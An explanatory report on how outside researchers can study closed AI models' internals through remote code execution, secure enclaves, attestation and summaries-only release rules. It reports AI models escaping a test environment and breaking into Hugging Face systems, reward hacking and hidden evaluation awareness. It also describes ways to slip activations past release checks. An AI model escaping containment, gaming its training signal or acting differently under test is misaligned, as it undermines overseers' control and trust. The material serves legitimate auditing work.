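# Interpretability research on closed AI models when only summary statistics may leave

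## Studying the inside of a closed model from outside

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from the computation inside it, and not only from the text it produces. When a model's files are public, a researcher can record and change any number the model computes. The strongest language models are closed, which means that the company holding the model, called the provider, keeps the files on its own hardware and sells access to the outputs. An outsider who wants to study the inside of such a model needs an arrangement with the provider. For example, the outsider could send analysis code to run alongside the model on the provider's machines and take away only summary statistics, such as an accuracy, an average or a count. How much interpretability research can be done with only these statistics depends on the method.

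### Layers, heads and activations

Software splits text into short pieces called tokens before a language model processes it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often dozens.

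A researcher might want to know whether a model internally represents the statement "Lyon is a city in Spain" as false. This is different from whether the model will answer "false" when asked, because a model can state a falsehood even when its own computation carries the information that it is false.

Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the usual design a layer has two parts. The attention heads come first: at a given token, each head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones and copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. A head working at "Spain" might bring in information from "Lyon". Then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and may supply associations the model learned in training, such as the one between Lyon and France. Both parts write by addition, so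 for any one token

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the heads + output of the feed-forward network.

After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. They determine what each head and each network does, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular prompt. For instance, the residual stream at the final full stop after layer 20 is an activation, and in a large model it is a list of several thousand numbers. If the model represents falsity, the activations at some layer and token should differ consistently between false and true statements.

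For example (with invented figures), a researcher could write 2,000 statements, half of them false, and collect the layer-20 activation at the full stop of each. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, on 1,500 of the statements and tests it on the other 500. If the probe sorts 94 per cent correctly, the layer-20 activations contain information about truth in a form that a simple classifier can read. The experiment reduces 16 million numbers (2,000 activations of 8,000 numbers each) to one percentage.

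### What the provider protects

The researcher wrote the prompts in that experiment, so they are not secret. The provider's secret is the function that turns prompts into activations, which is defined by the model's weights and its architecture (how its parts connect). Each activation released is an example of that function's output. Its length reveals the width of the residual stream, and a full set of activations reveals the number of layers. With enough pairs of prompts and activations, a competitor could in principle train a second model to reproduce them. If the prompts come from the provider's training data or users' conversations, the prompts are sensitive as well as the activations.

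Much more limited access can also reveal details of a model's architecture. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovers such details from the log-probabilities a model returns with its text. The model computes its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens by applying one fixed matrix to a residual stream of far fewer numbers, say 8,000. The score lists from any number of prompts therefore span at most 8,000 independent directions, and an attacker who collects enough lists can count the directions to find the width of the residual stream.

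The most detailed public attempt to grade these dangers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. With support from Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to build a matrix of access types against security risks. They rate read access to a model's internals as high risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and medium risk for reconstruction of the model's capabilities, bypassing of its safety training, weaponisation and compromise of credentials. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism of the threat and that the attack would be significantly harder without it.

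The read-access rating covers activations together with weights and architecture, and its entry for theft concerns someone copying the weights out directly. It does not grade activations alone, let alone an average over 2,000 of them. Ordinary text querying, which providers sell to the public, is rated riskier than read access for bypassing safety training. Hurel and colleagues class any modification of activations as write access, which they consider the riskiest type overall, but they have in mind lasting tampering, such as backdoors and the removal of safety controls. A researcher who swaps one activation for another during a single run (activation patching) leaves the model unchanged. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and their proposed controls against theft include "no-export environments", which roughly describes a summaries-only arrangement.

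### Why not study an open model instead?

An easier approach is to run the experiment on a model with public weights and assume that the closed model works the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) examines that assumption on eleven models from four families: Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini.

They used classification tasks because a closed model's interface can supply the log-odds of an answer on such tasks. For the Lyon statement, that would be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "false" and the probability of "true". Comparing two models' log-odds shows how closely their predictions agree. But two models can give the same answer about Lyon and still depend on different words, so they also measured attribution by removing one piece of the input at a time and recording how much the log-odds changed. If removing "Spain" changes the log-odds a lot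 and removing "city" barely changes them, then "Spain" mattered to the answer.

Over the pooled data, models agreed substantially more in their predictions than in their attributions. The gap narrowed once the comparison took account of the correct answer, and it reversed on items that both models got right. So some of the apparent agreement in prediction reflected only a shared answer, not a finer match in confidence. The result on attention patterns is more of a problem for anyone hoping to transfer findings about internals between models. These patterns were highly stable across models, but they only weakly predicted which inputs had a causal effect on the answer. A researcher who found the same attention pattern in five open models could correctly predict it in a sixth and still explain little about what caused that model's answers.

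This evidence concerns classification and the influence of input words. It does not show that a closed model would lack a representation of falsity found in Llama, but it does mean that someone has to check by measuring the closed model itself.

### Forms of access

The options differ in what the researcher's methods can work on, and separately in what reaches the researcher.

| Form of access | What the methods can compute on | What the researcher sees |
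|---|---|---|
| Text-only interface | Prompts and outputs | Generated text, sometimes token probabilities |
| Remote execution, summaries returned | Internals, on the provider's machines | Accuracies, averages and counts over many examples |
| Remote execution, raw activations returned | Internals, on the provider's machines | The activations of individual prompts |
| Researchers embedded at the company | Whatever internal systems the agreement covers | Individual cases, and often documents and staff, with limits on what they may publish |

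In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs", special interfaces for research, after interviews in which researchers described abandoning whole lines of work because they lacked access to suitable models. Interpretability was among the most demanding fields they looked at, because researchers often need to both inspect and modify a model's internals. Yet the core features they recommended were token scores, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and better documentation. They thought access to internals might become essential if interpretability methods matured.

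In 2026, the visible trend has been towards embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March, when a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither engagement was an interpretability study, and the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved.

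A broader programme followed on 16 November 2026 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Of these, Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the one assigned to study the model's internals. According to the announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse internals for monitoring and debugging training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire might look for signs of reward hacking, in which a model games its test or training signal without doing the task. Its earlier paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour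 and probes that detect it.

The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under rules that limited their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff get raw chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) from a handful of models. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder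 of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### The case for people and the case for code

Supporters of embedding think that much of the danger lies outside the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) holds that tests of the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points to risks from a company's internal use of its models, risks that depend on the procedures and controls around a model, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's capacity to tell a test from real use and behave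 accordingly. A person on site might learn by asking that a company's monitoring misses half its deployments, which no statistic about activations would reveal.

Advocates of restricted remote access start from the fact that both developers and evaluators have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, want arrangements that protect both parties, since a test set loses its value once the developer has seen it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) accept that evaluators must examine more than a model's outputs and look for technical safeguards that would let them do so remotely. In their January paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues say that an interface can offer some internal analyses without handing over the parameters, but that the privacy tools behind such schemes must become more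 efficient and less burdensome. One such tool is the secure enclave, hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read.

The two camps overlap on security. Charnock and colleagues, who argue for embedding, count stronger physical control over sensitive systems among its benefits. But they concede that it may put more intellectual property at risk than remote work does, because people on site come across things they were not looking for. Embedded evaluators are good at finding the unexpected for the same reason. Submitted code returns only what its author asked for, which protects the provider's intellectual property but limits what the researcher can discover.

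### What code must compute on and what a researcher must see

Arguments for deeper access tend to combine two separate needs, computing with a model's activations and taking those activations off the provider's machines. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, asks that evaluators receive intermediate activations, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Its best example is Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, which used probes and a tool that puts activations into words. The analysis found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for the spoken kind. Computing the first figure required activations, but the figure can leave the provider's machines without them. The tool's verbal output is not a summary statistic, because it concerns individual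 cases, and a person or program had to read it before the percentage could be calculated.

Nearly every interpretability method requires code that computes on the model's internals, and remote execution can in principle fully meet that need. How much the researcher must see depends on the question. A number can show whether a probe separates true statements from false ones at layer 20, but researchers usually look at examples to find out what a part of the model is responding to. Apollo Research describes an intermediate arrangement in which an independent third party reviews the sensitive internals and reports only the conclusion. The public still receives only a summary, but someone outside the company has examined the internals it is based on.

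Even the simple probe experiment can require results on single prompts. A score of 94 per cent on 500 test statements leaves 30 errors. If most of those 30 statements contain the word "not", the probe may have learned something about wording, which would weaken the claim that it detects truth. The researcher wrote all 500 statements, but cannot see which 30 failed under a rule that lets out only summaries of many examples, because that list consists of results on single prompts. The researcher can still get the accuracy on negated statements as a separate number, if they think to ask for it.

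## How a remote job runs, from submitted code to released number

To run the truth probe on a closed model, a researcher would write the analysis code, test it on an open model and submit it to the provider. After approving the code, the provider would attach it to the running model. The whole experiment would run on machines the provider controls. A person or a program would then check whether the probe's accuracy could be sent to the researcher.

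Most of these steps have been implemented, but not yet in a single system. NDIF, an academic service, runs outsiders' interpretability code on open models and returns whatever they ask for. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, has managed approval and execution for tests of a closed model, but those tests examined only the model's answers. The closest to a complete job is a 2026 demonstration that ran interpretability code inside a secure enclave, but it also used an open model.

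### Writing and testing the code

An open model is the best place to start because the researcher can inspect everything. For the Lyon statement, they can print the token at each position and confirm that the code reads the activation at the full stop. They then have to adapt the code to a closed model, which may have different layer names, a different residual stream width and a tokenizer that splits the sentence differently. Wrong names or widths usually make the code crash, but a different split can make it read the wrong token without crashing.

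The software library NNsight lets researchers run nearly the same code locally or on a remote server. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an extension of PyTorch, a standard Python library for neural networks. In one of the paper's examples, a few lines of code activate three neurons in one layer of a Llama model, so that it produces "lie" instead of "truth". Adding `remote=True` to those lines sends the experiment to a server.

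NNsight records the lines of code and runs them together at the end, so it can catch some mistakes before running anything. During recording, it can use fake tensors, which are arrays with a shape and a number type but no contents, to check that the parts of the experiment are compatible. A probe built for 4,096 numbers per token would fail this check on a model with 8,192, before the job had used any of the provider's computing time.

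That check works only if the provider reveals the shapes. PySyft users write their code against mocks, which have the same interface as the real model or dataset but invented contents. In a 2024 trial of PySyft, the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which did not matter because the model was public. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that a realistic version would have to hide parts of the architecture, and they suggest adding NNsight to do this. A mock can show that the code runs to the end, but not that it gives the right answer. On random activations, a probe should score about 50 per cent whether the code reads the full stop or the wrong token.

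### The intervention graph

NNsight treats a model's computation as a graph of values and the operations that connect them. It turns the recorded experiment into a second, smaller graph, called the intervention graph, and links the two with getters and setters. A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a value back. The truth probe needs only a getter at layer 20. Activation patching needs both a getter and a setter, for example to copy the layer-20 activation from a run on "Lyon is a city in France" into a run on "Lyon is a city in Spain".

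The combined graph must not contain a loop. A user cannot feed the output of layer 30 into layer 20 during the same run, because layer 30 depends on layer 20.

Values computed in the experiment stay on the server unless the user marks them with `.save()`. In the probe job, the user would mark the accuracy but not the 2,000 activations.

This marking is a natural place for a release check, because before the job runs the provider has a complete list of the values that will come back, and the graph shows how the job will compute each one. A checking program could trace the saved accuracy back through an average over 500 comparisons to the probe's predictions. It could reject a job that saved the output of layer 20 directly. NNsight covers PyTorch's 217 basic operations, so the checker would have to handle a fixed set of operations rather than all of Python. But an average in the graph does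 not guarantee a summary, since an average over one statement is that statement's value. The provider still needs a rule about what counts as a summary, and a second check on the actual numbers after the run.

NDIF has no such check, because its models are open and there is nothing to protect. The Llama example saves the model's entire output. NDIF keeps the computation on the server for speed. In Petals, an older system that spreads a model over many volunteers' machines, a user who wants to change an activation has to receive it, edit it and send it back. NDIF was much faster on such experiments. It also keeps large models loaded and lets many users share one copy, so nobody has to wait for the weights to load. A closed-model provider that shared a model this way would have to stop one researcher's job from reading another researcher's prompts or altering their results.

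### Review and approval

With PySyft, a person decides whether submitted code may run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 case at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion loaded data about its recommendation algorithm onto a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data. The researchers asked whether the algorithm amplifies suggestive videos, and submitted this question with their code and an explanation of it. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run. The researchers learned that the algorithm does not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the real data. This was a summaries-only study of a company's system, though it examined recommendations rather than a model's internals.

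In every deployment so far, Beers and Toner note, the model owner could reject any research question, which is an obvious weakness. They suggest legislation as a fallback.

Code is harder to review when it is secret. An evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers, and a provider will want to hide the code that runs its model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code and prove that those parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This would stop hidden code from copying the weights to an outside server, but permitted arithmetic could still pack an activation into the later digits of a number reported as an accuracy, so the result needs a separate check.

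Approval also takes time. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on and running one small job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Interpretability researchers often revise an analysis many times a day. At about 27 minutes of discussion per version, twenty versions would need nine hours of meetings. A provider could approve a class of jobs in advance and let a program check each new version, but it would then rely heavily on that program.

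### Attaching the code to the running model

NNsight lets users intervene almost anywhere in a model. vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2026, is faster but less flexible. It plugs into vLLM, software for serving large models efficiently, and at release it worked only on the residual stream. That is enough for the truth probe, but a study of individual attention heads would need extra code.

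In its developers' test, vLLM-Lens recorded one layer's activations at every token while a model with 30 billion parameters generated 1,000 answers. It was 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight then available for vLLM, and about 20 per cent slower than vLLM without any recording. A newer version of NNsight, still in development at the time, matched vLLM-Lens's speed on a single GPU (the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic) but was 1.9 times slower on four. Speed matters in practice at the scale of closed models. Testing three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with vLLM-Lens took under four and a half minutes on Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters.

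vLLM-Lens runs more slowly in an enclave. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight GPUs and a platform from the enclave company Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave added 33.4 per cent to the running time with vLLM-Lens attached, but 6.7 per cent when the model was just generating text.

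The difference comes from how the computer's main processor directs the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, which vLLM normally records once and then replays with a single instruction per token. vLLM-Lens collects activations through hooks, small pieces of Python that run as each layer finishes. Replaying a recording skips the hooks, so vLLM-Lens has to turn recording off and have the processor issue each operation individually. The enclave doesn't slow the GPU's arithmetic, but it slows communication between the GPU and the processor because everything that passes between them must be encrypted. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that issuing one operation took about twice as long in an enclave on Nvidia's Hopper chips and 3.5 times as long on the newer Blackwell chips. Pour Demain used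 Hopper chips.

Most of the slowdown would occur without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for what appears to be a second model. A test took 0.445 seconds in normal operation, 1.567 seconds with vLLM-Lens and 2.168 seconds with vLLM-Lens in an enclave. Switching off the recording made the test take about three and a half times as long, and the enclave then added 38 per cent. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that a future version could switch off the recording only for the layers under study.

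The overhead of ordinary text generation in an enclave varies too. Verma and Drean measured overheads from about 1 per cent, with serving software adapted to enclaves, to more than 100 per cent, when unadapted software handled few requests at once. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of a November event in Brussels, gives a figure of 5 to 7 per cent, which matches the GLM-5.1 result without interpretability tools. Even a third more time would not be a serious obstacle for a job like the truth probe, since the run on Kimi K2.5 would take about six minutes instead of four and a half.

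### A design for closed models

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system for the whole job. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator's code reaches it through an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of commands that supply analytical signals without revealing the parameters. Results leave through a controlled channel that limits how much of the model an evaluator could extract. To encourage more providers to take part, the paper offers three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties.

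According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the instrumentation interface is still a design that someone has to build and test. The interface matters most for research from summaries because it determines which methods an outsider can use. An interface that exposed only the residual stream would allow the truth probe but rule out most work on attention heads.

Pour Demain has built something similar on a smaller scale. Its planned system would let an auditor record activations, steer the model by changing them, see which parts of the model handle which tokens and calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. The GLM-5.1 demonstration included controls on access and on what data could leave, but it involved no provider's secrets, so it did not test which statistics a provider would be willing to release. As of November 2026, a European pilot was still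 a proposal.

### What left the boundary in two trials

OpenMined, Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute took part in the 2024 trial. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for confidential test questions. The enclave ran the model on the questions, sent the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

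In August 2026 Google DeepMind ran the first such test with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts for eliciting harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either.

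Accounts differ on what AVERI received. A diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account, says that AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run and gave Google a confidential report. AVERI could hardly have graded the run without the individual responses. If it had them, text from single prompts left the enclave, and the pilot did not follow an aggregate-only rule, under which a result may leave only if it summarises many examples. The partners published no safety score for the model.

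Both trials tested the models' outputs, not their internals. They show that two organisations can agree on code and run it in an enclave without exchanging weights or test questions. The Gemini pilot also shows that a large company will do this with a real product. Letting an outsider's code read activations is a bigger step, because the results could reveal how the model works.

A provider that can't see the results also can't check them by hand before release. Google, for example, could not have inspected the Gemini responses before they left. In a study of internals, the provider would have to either see the results or rely on an automatic check that both sides had approved beforehand.

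### Debugging without seeing the data

Suppose the probe scores 94 per cent on Llama and 61 per cent on the closed model. The closed model may not represent truth clearly at layer 20, or the code may have a bug. For example, software that processes statements in batches often pads the shorter ones with blank tokens to make them all the same length. If the padding comes at the end, code that reads the last position will read a blank for every short statement. A researcher who could look at the tokens would find this bug within minutes.

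The usual debugging tools can reveal what the boundary is supposed to protect. When two arrays have incompatible dimensions, PyTorch's error message gives the dimensions of both, so a researcher who wrongly assumed a width of 4,096 could learn the true width from it. A line in a log file can contain an entire activation. A crash can also reveal information, since someone could write code that crashes whenever a chosen number in an activation is positive. Error messages and logs therefore have to go through the release check like any other output. A provider might return only a line number and a standard code for the type of error, and limit how many failed jobs a researcher may submit.

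Enclaves have the same problem in ordinary commercial use. *INTCC* (2026) cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that unrestricted debugging makes it almost impossible to protect the data. The paper proposes giving the user placeholders that refer to data inside the enclave. The user can work with these interactively, using familiar commands, while the system enforces rules on what the user may do. This would make experimenting easier, but the user still could not see the protected values.

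A researcher can compensate by including tests whose answers they already know. For example, they can run the same job in the same enclave on an open model they have already studied in full. If the accuracy matches the earlier result, the submission, computation and release steps are probably working. The padding bug might still appear only on the closed model, because different software prepares its text.

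Other controls can run on the closed model itself and return only a summary:

- The job counts how many of the 2,000 chosen positions contain a full stop. Any count below 2,000 means that the code is reading some wrong tokens, which would expose the padding bug immediately.
- The job shuffles the true and false labels and trains the probe again. With 500 test statements, the score should be 50 per cent, give or take about 4 points. A much higher score suggests that some test statements also appeared in the training set.
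- In a patching experiment, the job replaces an activation with an exact copy of itself. The model's output should not change.

Each control adds another number to check before release, and the researcher has to plan the control before submitting the job. Controls catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated.

### What attestation proves about a number

Without the raw activations, a researcher cannot recalculate the 94 per cent and must trust that the provider ran the right code on the right model. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware showing which software is running in an enclave, reduces the need for that trust.

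*Double Blind Evals* explains the mechanism. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine signature. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number from the researcher, which proves that the signature is not an old one. The researcher, or someone they trust, builds the same software from its public source code and checks that the hashes match. The researcher sends their prompts only after this check succeeds. The lowest layers of software are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer for those.

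The approved software can also compute fingerprints of the weights and the prompts and sign them along with the result. The researcher then has good evidence that this code, run on these files, produced 94 per cent. A fingerprint doesn't show that the provider serves the same file to its customers, so it is not enough to support McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a provider could have commercial reasons to submit one version for evaluation and deploy another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype intended to close this gap by publishing signed benchmark results in a public registry, so that users can verify that the system they are talking to is one that passed.

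Attestation does not show that the analysis is sound. If the code reads padding instead of full stops, the enclave will still produce a valid signature for a meaningless accuracy figure. The signature would also be valid if someone had run twenty probes and reported only the best one, which readers could detect only from a complete record of the jobs. The 2024 trial kept a shared log of all actions, which participants could review.

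The hardware is not perfectly secure either. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though it still adds significant protection. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not collude against the user. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. MINT Research lists two more weaknesses that the technical report acknowledges: outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, and some of Google's model code was neither open to inspection nor restricted to the agreed list of functions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

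## What counts as a summary, and when an analysis needs more

A provider that agrees to release only summaries needs a definition of "summary" that a person or program can apply. "An average over many examples" is a reasonable start, but some averages reveal a single activation, and others contain more numbers than the data they summarise. Four properties of a release matter: how many examples it combines, how many numbers it contains, how precise those numbers are, and whether the researcher chose the examples.

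The truth probe's accuracy does well on the first three. It combines the results on 500 test statements into one number with only 501 possible values, which fits in nine bits. The provider can round it to the nearest 0.2 per cent without losing any information, and this leaves no spare digits for smuggling out other data. The researcher chose the statements, which matters little for one accuracy but a great deal for some other releases.

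Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 prompts through a model whose residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide and records one activation per prompt.

| Release | Distinct numbers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 81,920,000 | 10,000 × 8,192 |
| Inner products between all pairs of prompts | 50,005,000 | 10,000 × 10,001 ÷ 2 |
| Covariance matrix | 33,558,528 | 8,192 × 8,193 ÷ 2 |
| Mean activation | 8,192 | one per coordinate |
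| Probe accuracy | 1 | |

The covariance matrix records how each pair of coordinates varies together across the prompts. The entry for coordinates 5 and 9 equals the entry for 9 and 5, so only about half the entries are distinct. Each entry is an average over all 10,000 prompts, yet the matrix has 41 per cent as many numbers as the raw activations. Its size depends only on the model's width, so with fewer than 4,096 prompts it has more numbers than the activations. For the 2,000 statements in the truth experiment, it would be about twice the size of the activations the provider wanted to keep.

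### Averages that expose single prompts

The simplest way to get around a minimum number of examples is to submit the same prompt 1,000 times, because the mean of 1,000 identical activations is that activation. The provider could count only distinct prompts, but prompts that differ by a trailing space would still count as distinct and give almost the same result. A weighted average with nearly all its weight on one prompt also comes close to revealing that prompt's activation.

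Two ordinary means can also reveal an activation when someone combines them. Let m₁ be the mean over 10,000 prompts and m₂ the mean over the same prompts with one left out. The activation of the missing prompt is

x = 10,000 × m₁ − 9,999 × m₂

Each mean would pass a check applied to it alone. Rounding helps, because the multiplication magnifies rounding errors. If the provider rounds both means to two decimal places, each can be wrong by 0.005, and the recovered value can be wrong by almost 100, which makes it useless to someone looking for a value between −5 and 5. With only ten prompts, the error would be less than 0.1, so rounding protects averages over many prompts much better than averages over few. It also loses the researcher little precision when there are many prompts, because a mean over 10,000 values with a standard deviation of 1 is already uncertain by about 0.01. Another defence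 is to fix the prompts and subgroups before the first job, so that nobody can later ask about two nearly identical sets.

The inner product of two activations is a single number, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Researchers use tables of inner products to compare how two models organise the same prompts. One entry says little, since it reduces 16,384 numbers to one, but the whole table gives away almost everything. If the activations are the rows of a matrix X, the table is G = XXᵀ, and the squared distance between the activations of prompts i and j is

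|xᵢ − xⱼ|² = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ

The table therefore fixes the length of every activation and the distance between any two. Those lengths and distances determine the whole set of points except for a rotation or reflection around the origin. The table can't reveal which rotation or reflection is the real one, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix for any such transformation Q, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Anyone with the full table can compute 10,000 activations that match the real ones except for a rotation or reflection.

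The covariance matrix has a different weakness, which is that it describes in detail how the model uses its own coordinates. It does combine data across prompts, so with many prompts it does not determine any single activation. In both cases, the code can compute the large matrix on the provider's machines and release only one number derived from it, such as a similarity score.

### Tables that reveal the architecture

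If a researcher patches each attention head in turn and averages the effect over 10,000 prompts, a model with 80 layers of 64 heads produces a table of 5,120 averages. Each average would include enough prompts to meet any reasonable minimum count, but the table's shape would still reveal the number of layers and heads.

The code could instead report relative depth, for example that the effect peaks about 60 per cent of the way through the model. A more precise figure could reveal a minimum number of layers. A peak at 0.6125 of the model's depth, for instance, is layer 49 of 80, and only a model with at least 80 layers could produce that fraction. Rounding to the nearest tenth avoids this and still lets a researcher compare models of different sizes. The provider could also group the layers into a few bins and release one average for each.

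Coarse bins can hide the result a researcher is looking for. Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, studied sentences that introduce two people, such as John and Mary, and break off as one hands something to the other, as in "John gave the bag to". The model should continue with "Mary". They measured how much each part of the 12-layer model GPT-2-small raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John". Two heads in layer 9 raised it most, while one head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 lowered it. The layers are numbered from 0, so if they were grouped into four bins of three, all these heads would be in the last bin. Their effects would partly cancel, and the researcher might conclude that little happens there.

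Separate totals for helpful and harmful heads would solve that problem without revealing any more about the architecture. The researcher still could not identify the heads, so could not check whether the same head matters in another task. The code could run that check by finding the strongest head in the first task, testing it in the second and releasing only the size of the second effect.

### Rules from health research

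Health researchers have long worked with records they are not allowed to see. DataSHIELD is open-source software that sends an analysis to the servers where organisations keep their data and returns only summary statistics. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, has output checkers who review results before release.

Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, describe controls built into the software of the same name. Some functions create an object and leave it on the server, and others return a statistic to the analyst. By default, DataSHIELD does not return a table with a cell representing fewer than three people, or create a subset of fewer than three. It has no command for displaying the data, and its regression functions omit predicted values and residuals (the differences between predicted and actual values) because each of these values describes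 one person. The analyst can see the thresholds, but only the organisation that holds the data can change them.

OpenSAFELY is stricter about small numbers. According to its *Applying statistical disclosure control*, researchers must remove any statistic that describes seven or fewer patients, and should round the remaining counts to the nearest five. They must usually remove maximum and minimum values too, because "the oldest patient is 103" describes one person. The threshold used to be five, but a rounded count of 5 could then only have been 6 or 7, so OpenSAFELY raised the threshold to hide those counts too.

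Rounding mainly protects against someone subtracting one result from another to learn about an individual. OpenSAFELY gives the example of one table showing that 8 of 20 people aged 21 to 30 have heart disease, and another showing that 7 of the 19 men in that age group do. Together, the tables reveal that the group contains one woman and that she has heart disease. After rounding, both groups have 20 people, so subtraction no longer reveals her. The same problem arises with two mean activations taken over sets of prompts that differ by one prompt. OpenSAFELY's *updated output checking processes* reports that rounding has made little difference to the interpretation of most results, because the platform covers so many patients.

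The thresholds are partly conventional. *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the guidance from UK LLC, another British health-data service, sets the minimum at ten. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been*, calls the choice of threshold an unsolved problem. Some services avoid relying on a single number. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) contrasts fixed rules, which are clear and need no specialist training, with judgement based on principles, which better suits a wide range of analyses. Under either approach, checkers can treat some kinds of statistic as unsafe unless the researcher shows otherwise. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, sorts nearly all statistics into 14 classes whose members share the same risks and rules, with extreme values in a separate class from averages. Nobody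 appears to have made an equivalent list for interpretability results, though it would be sensible for a provider to write one.

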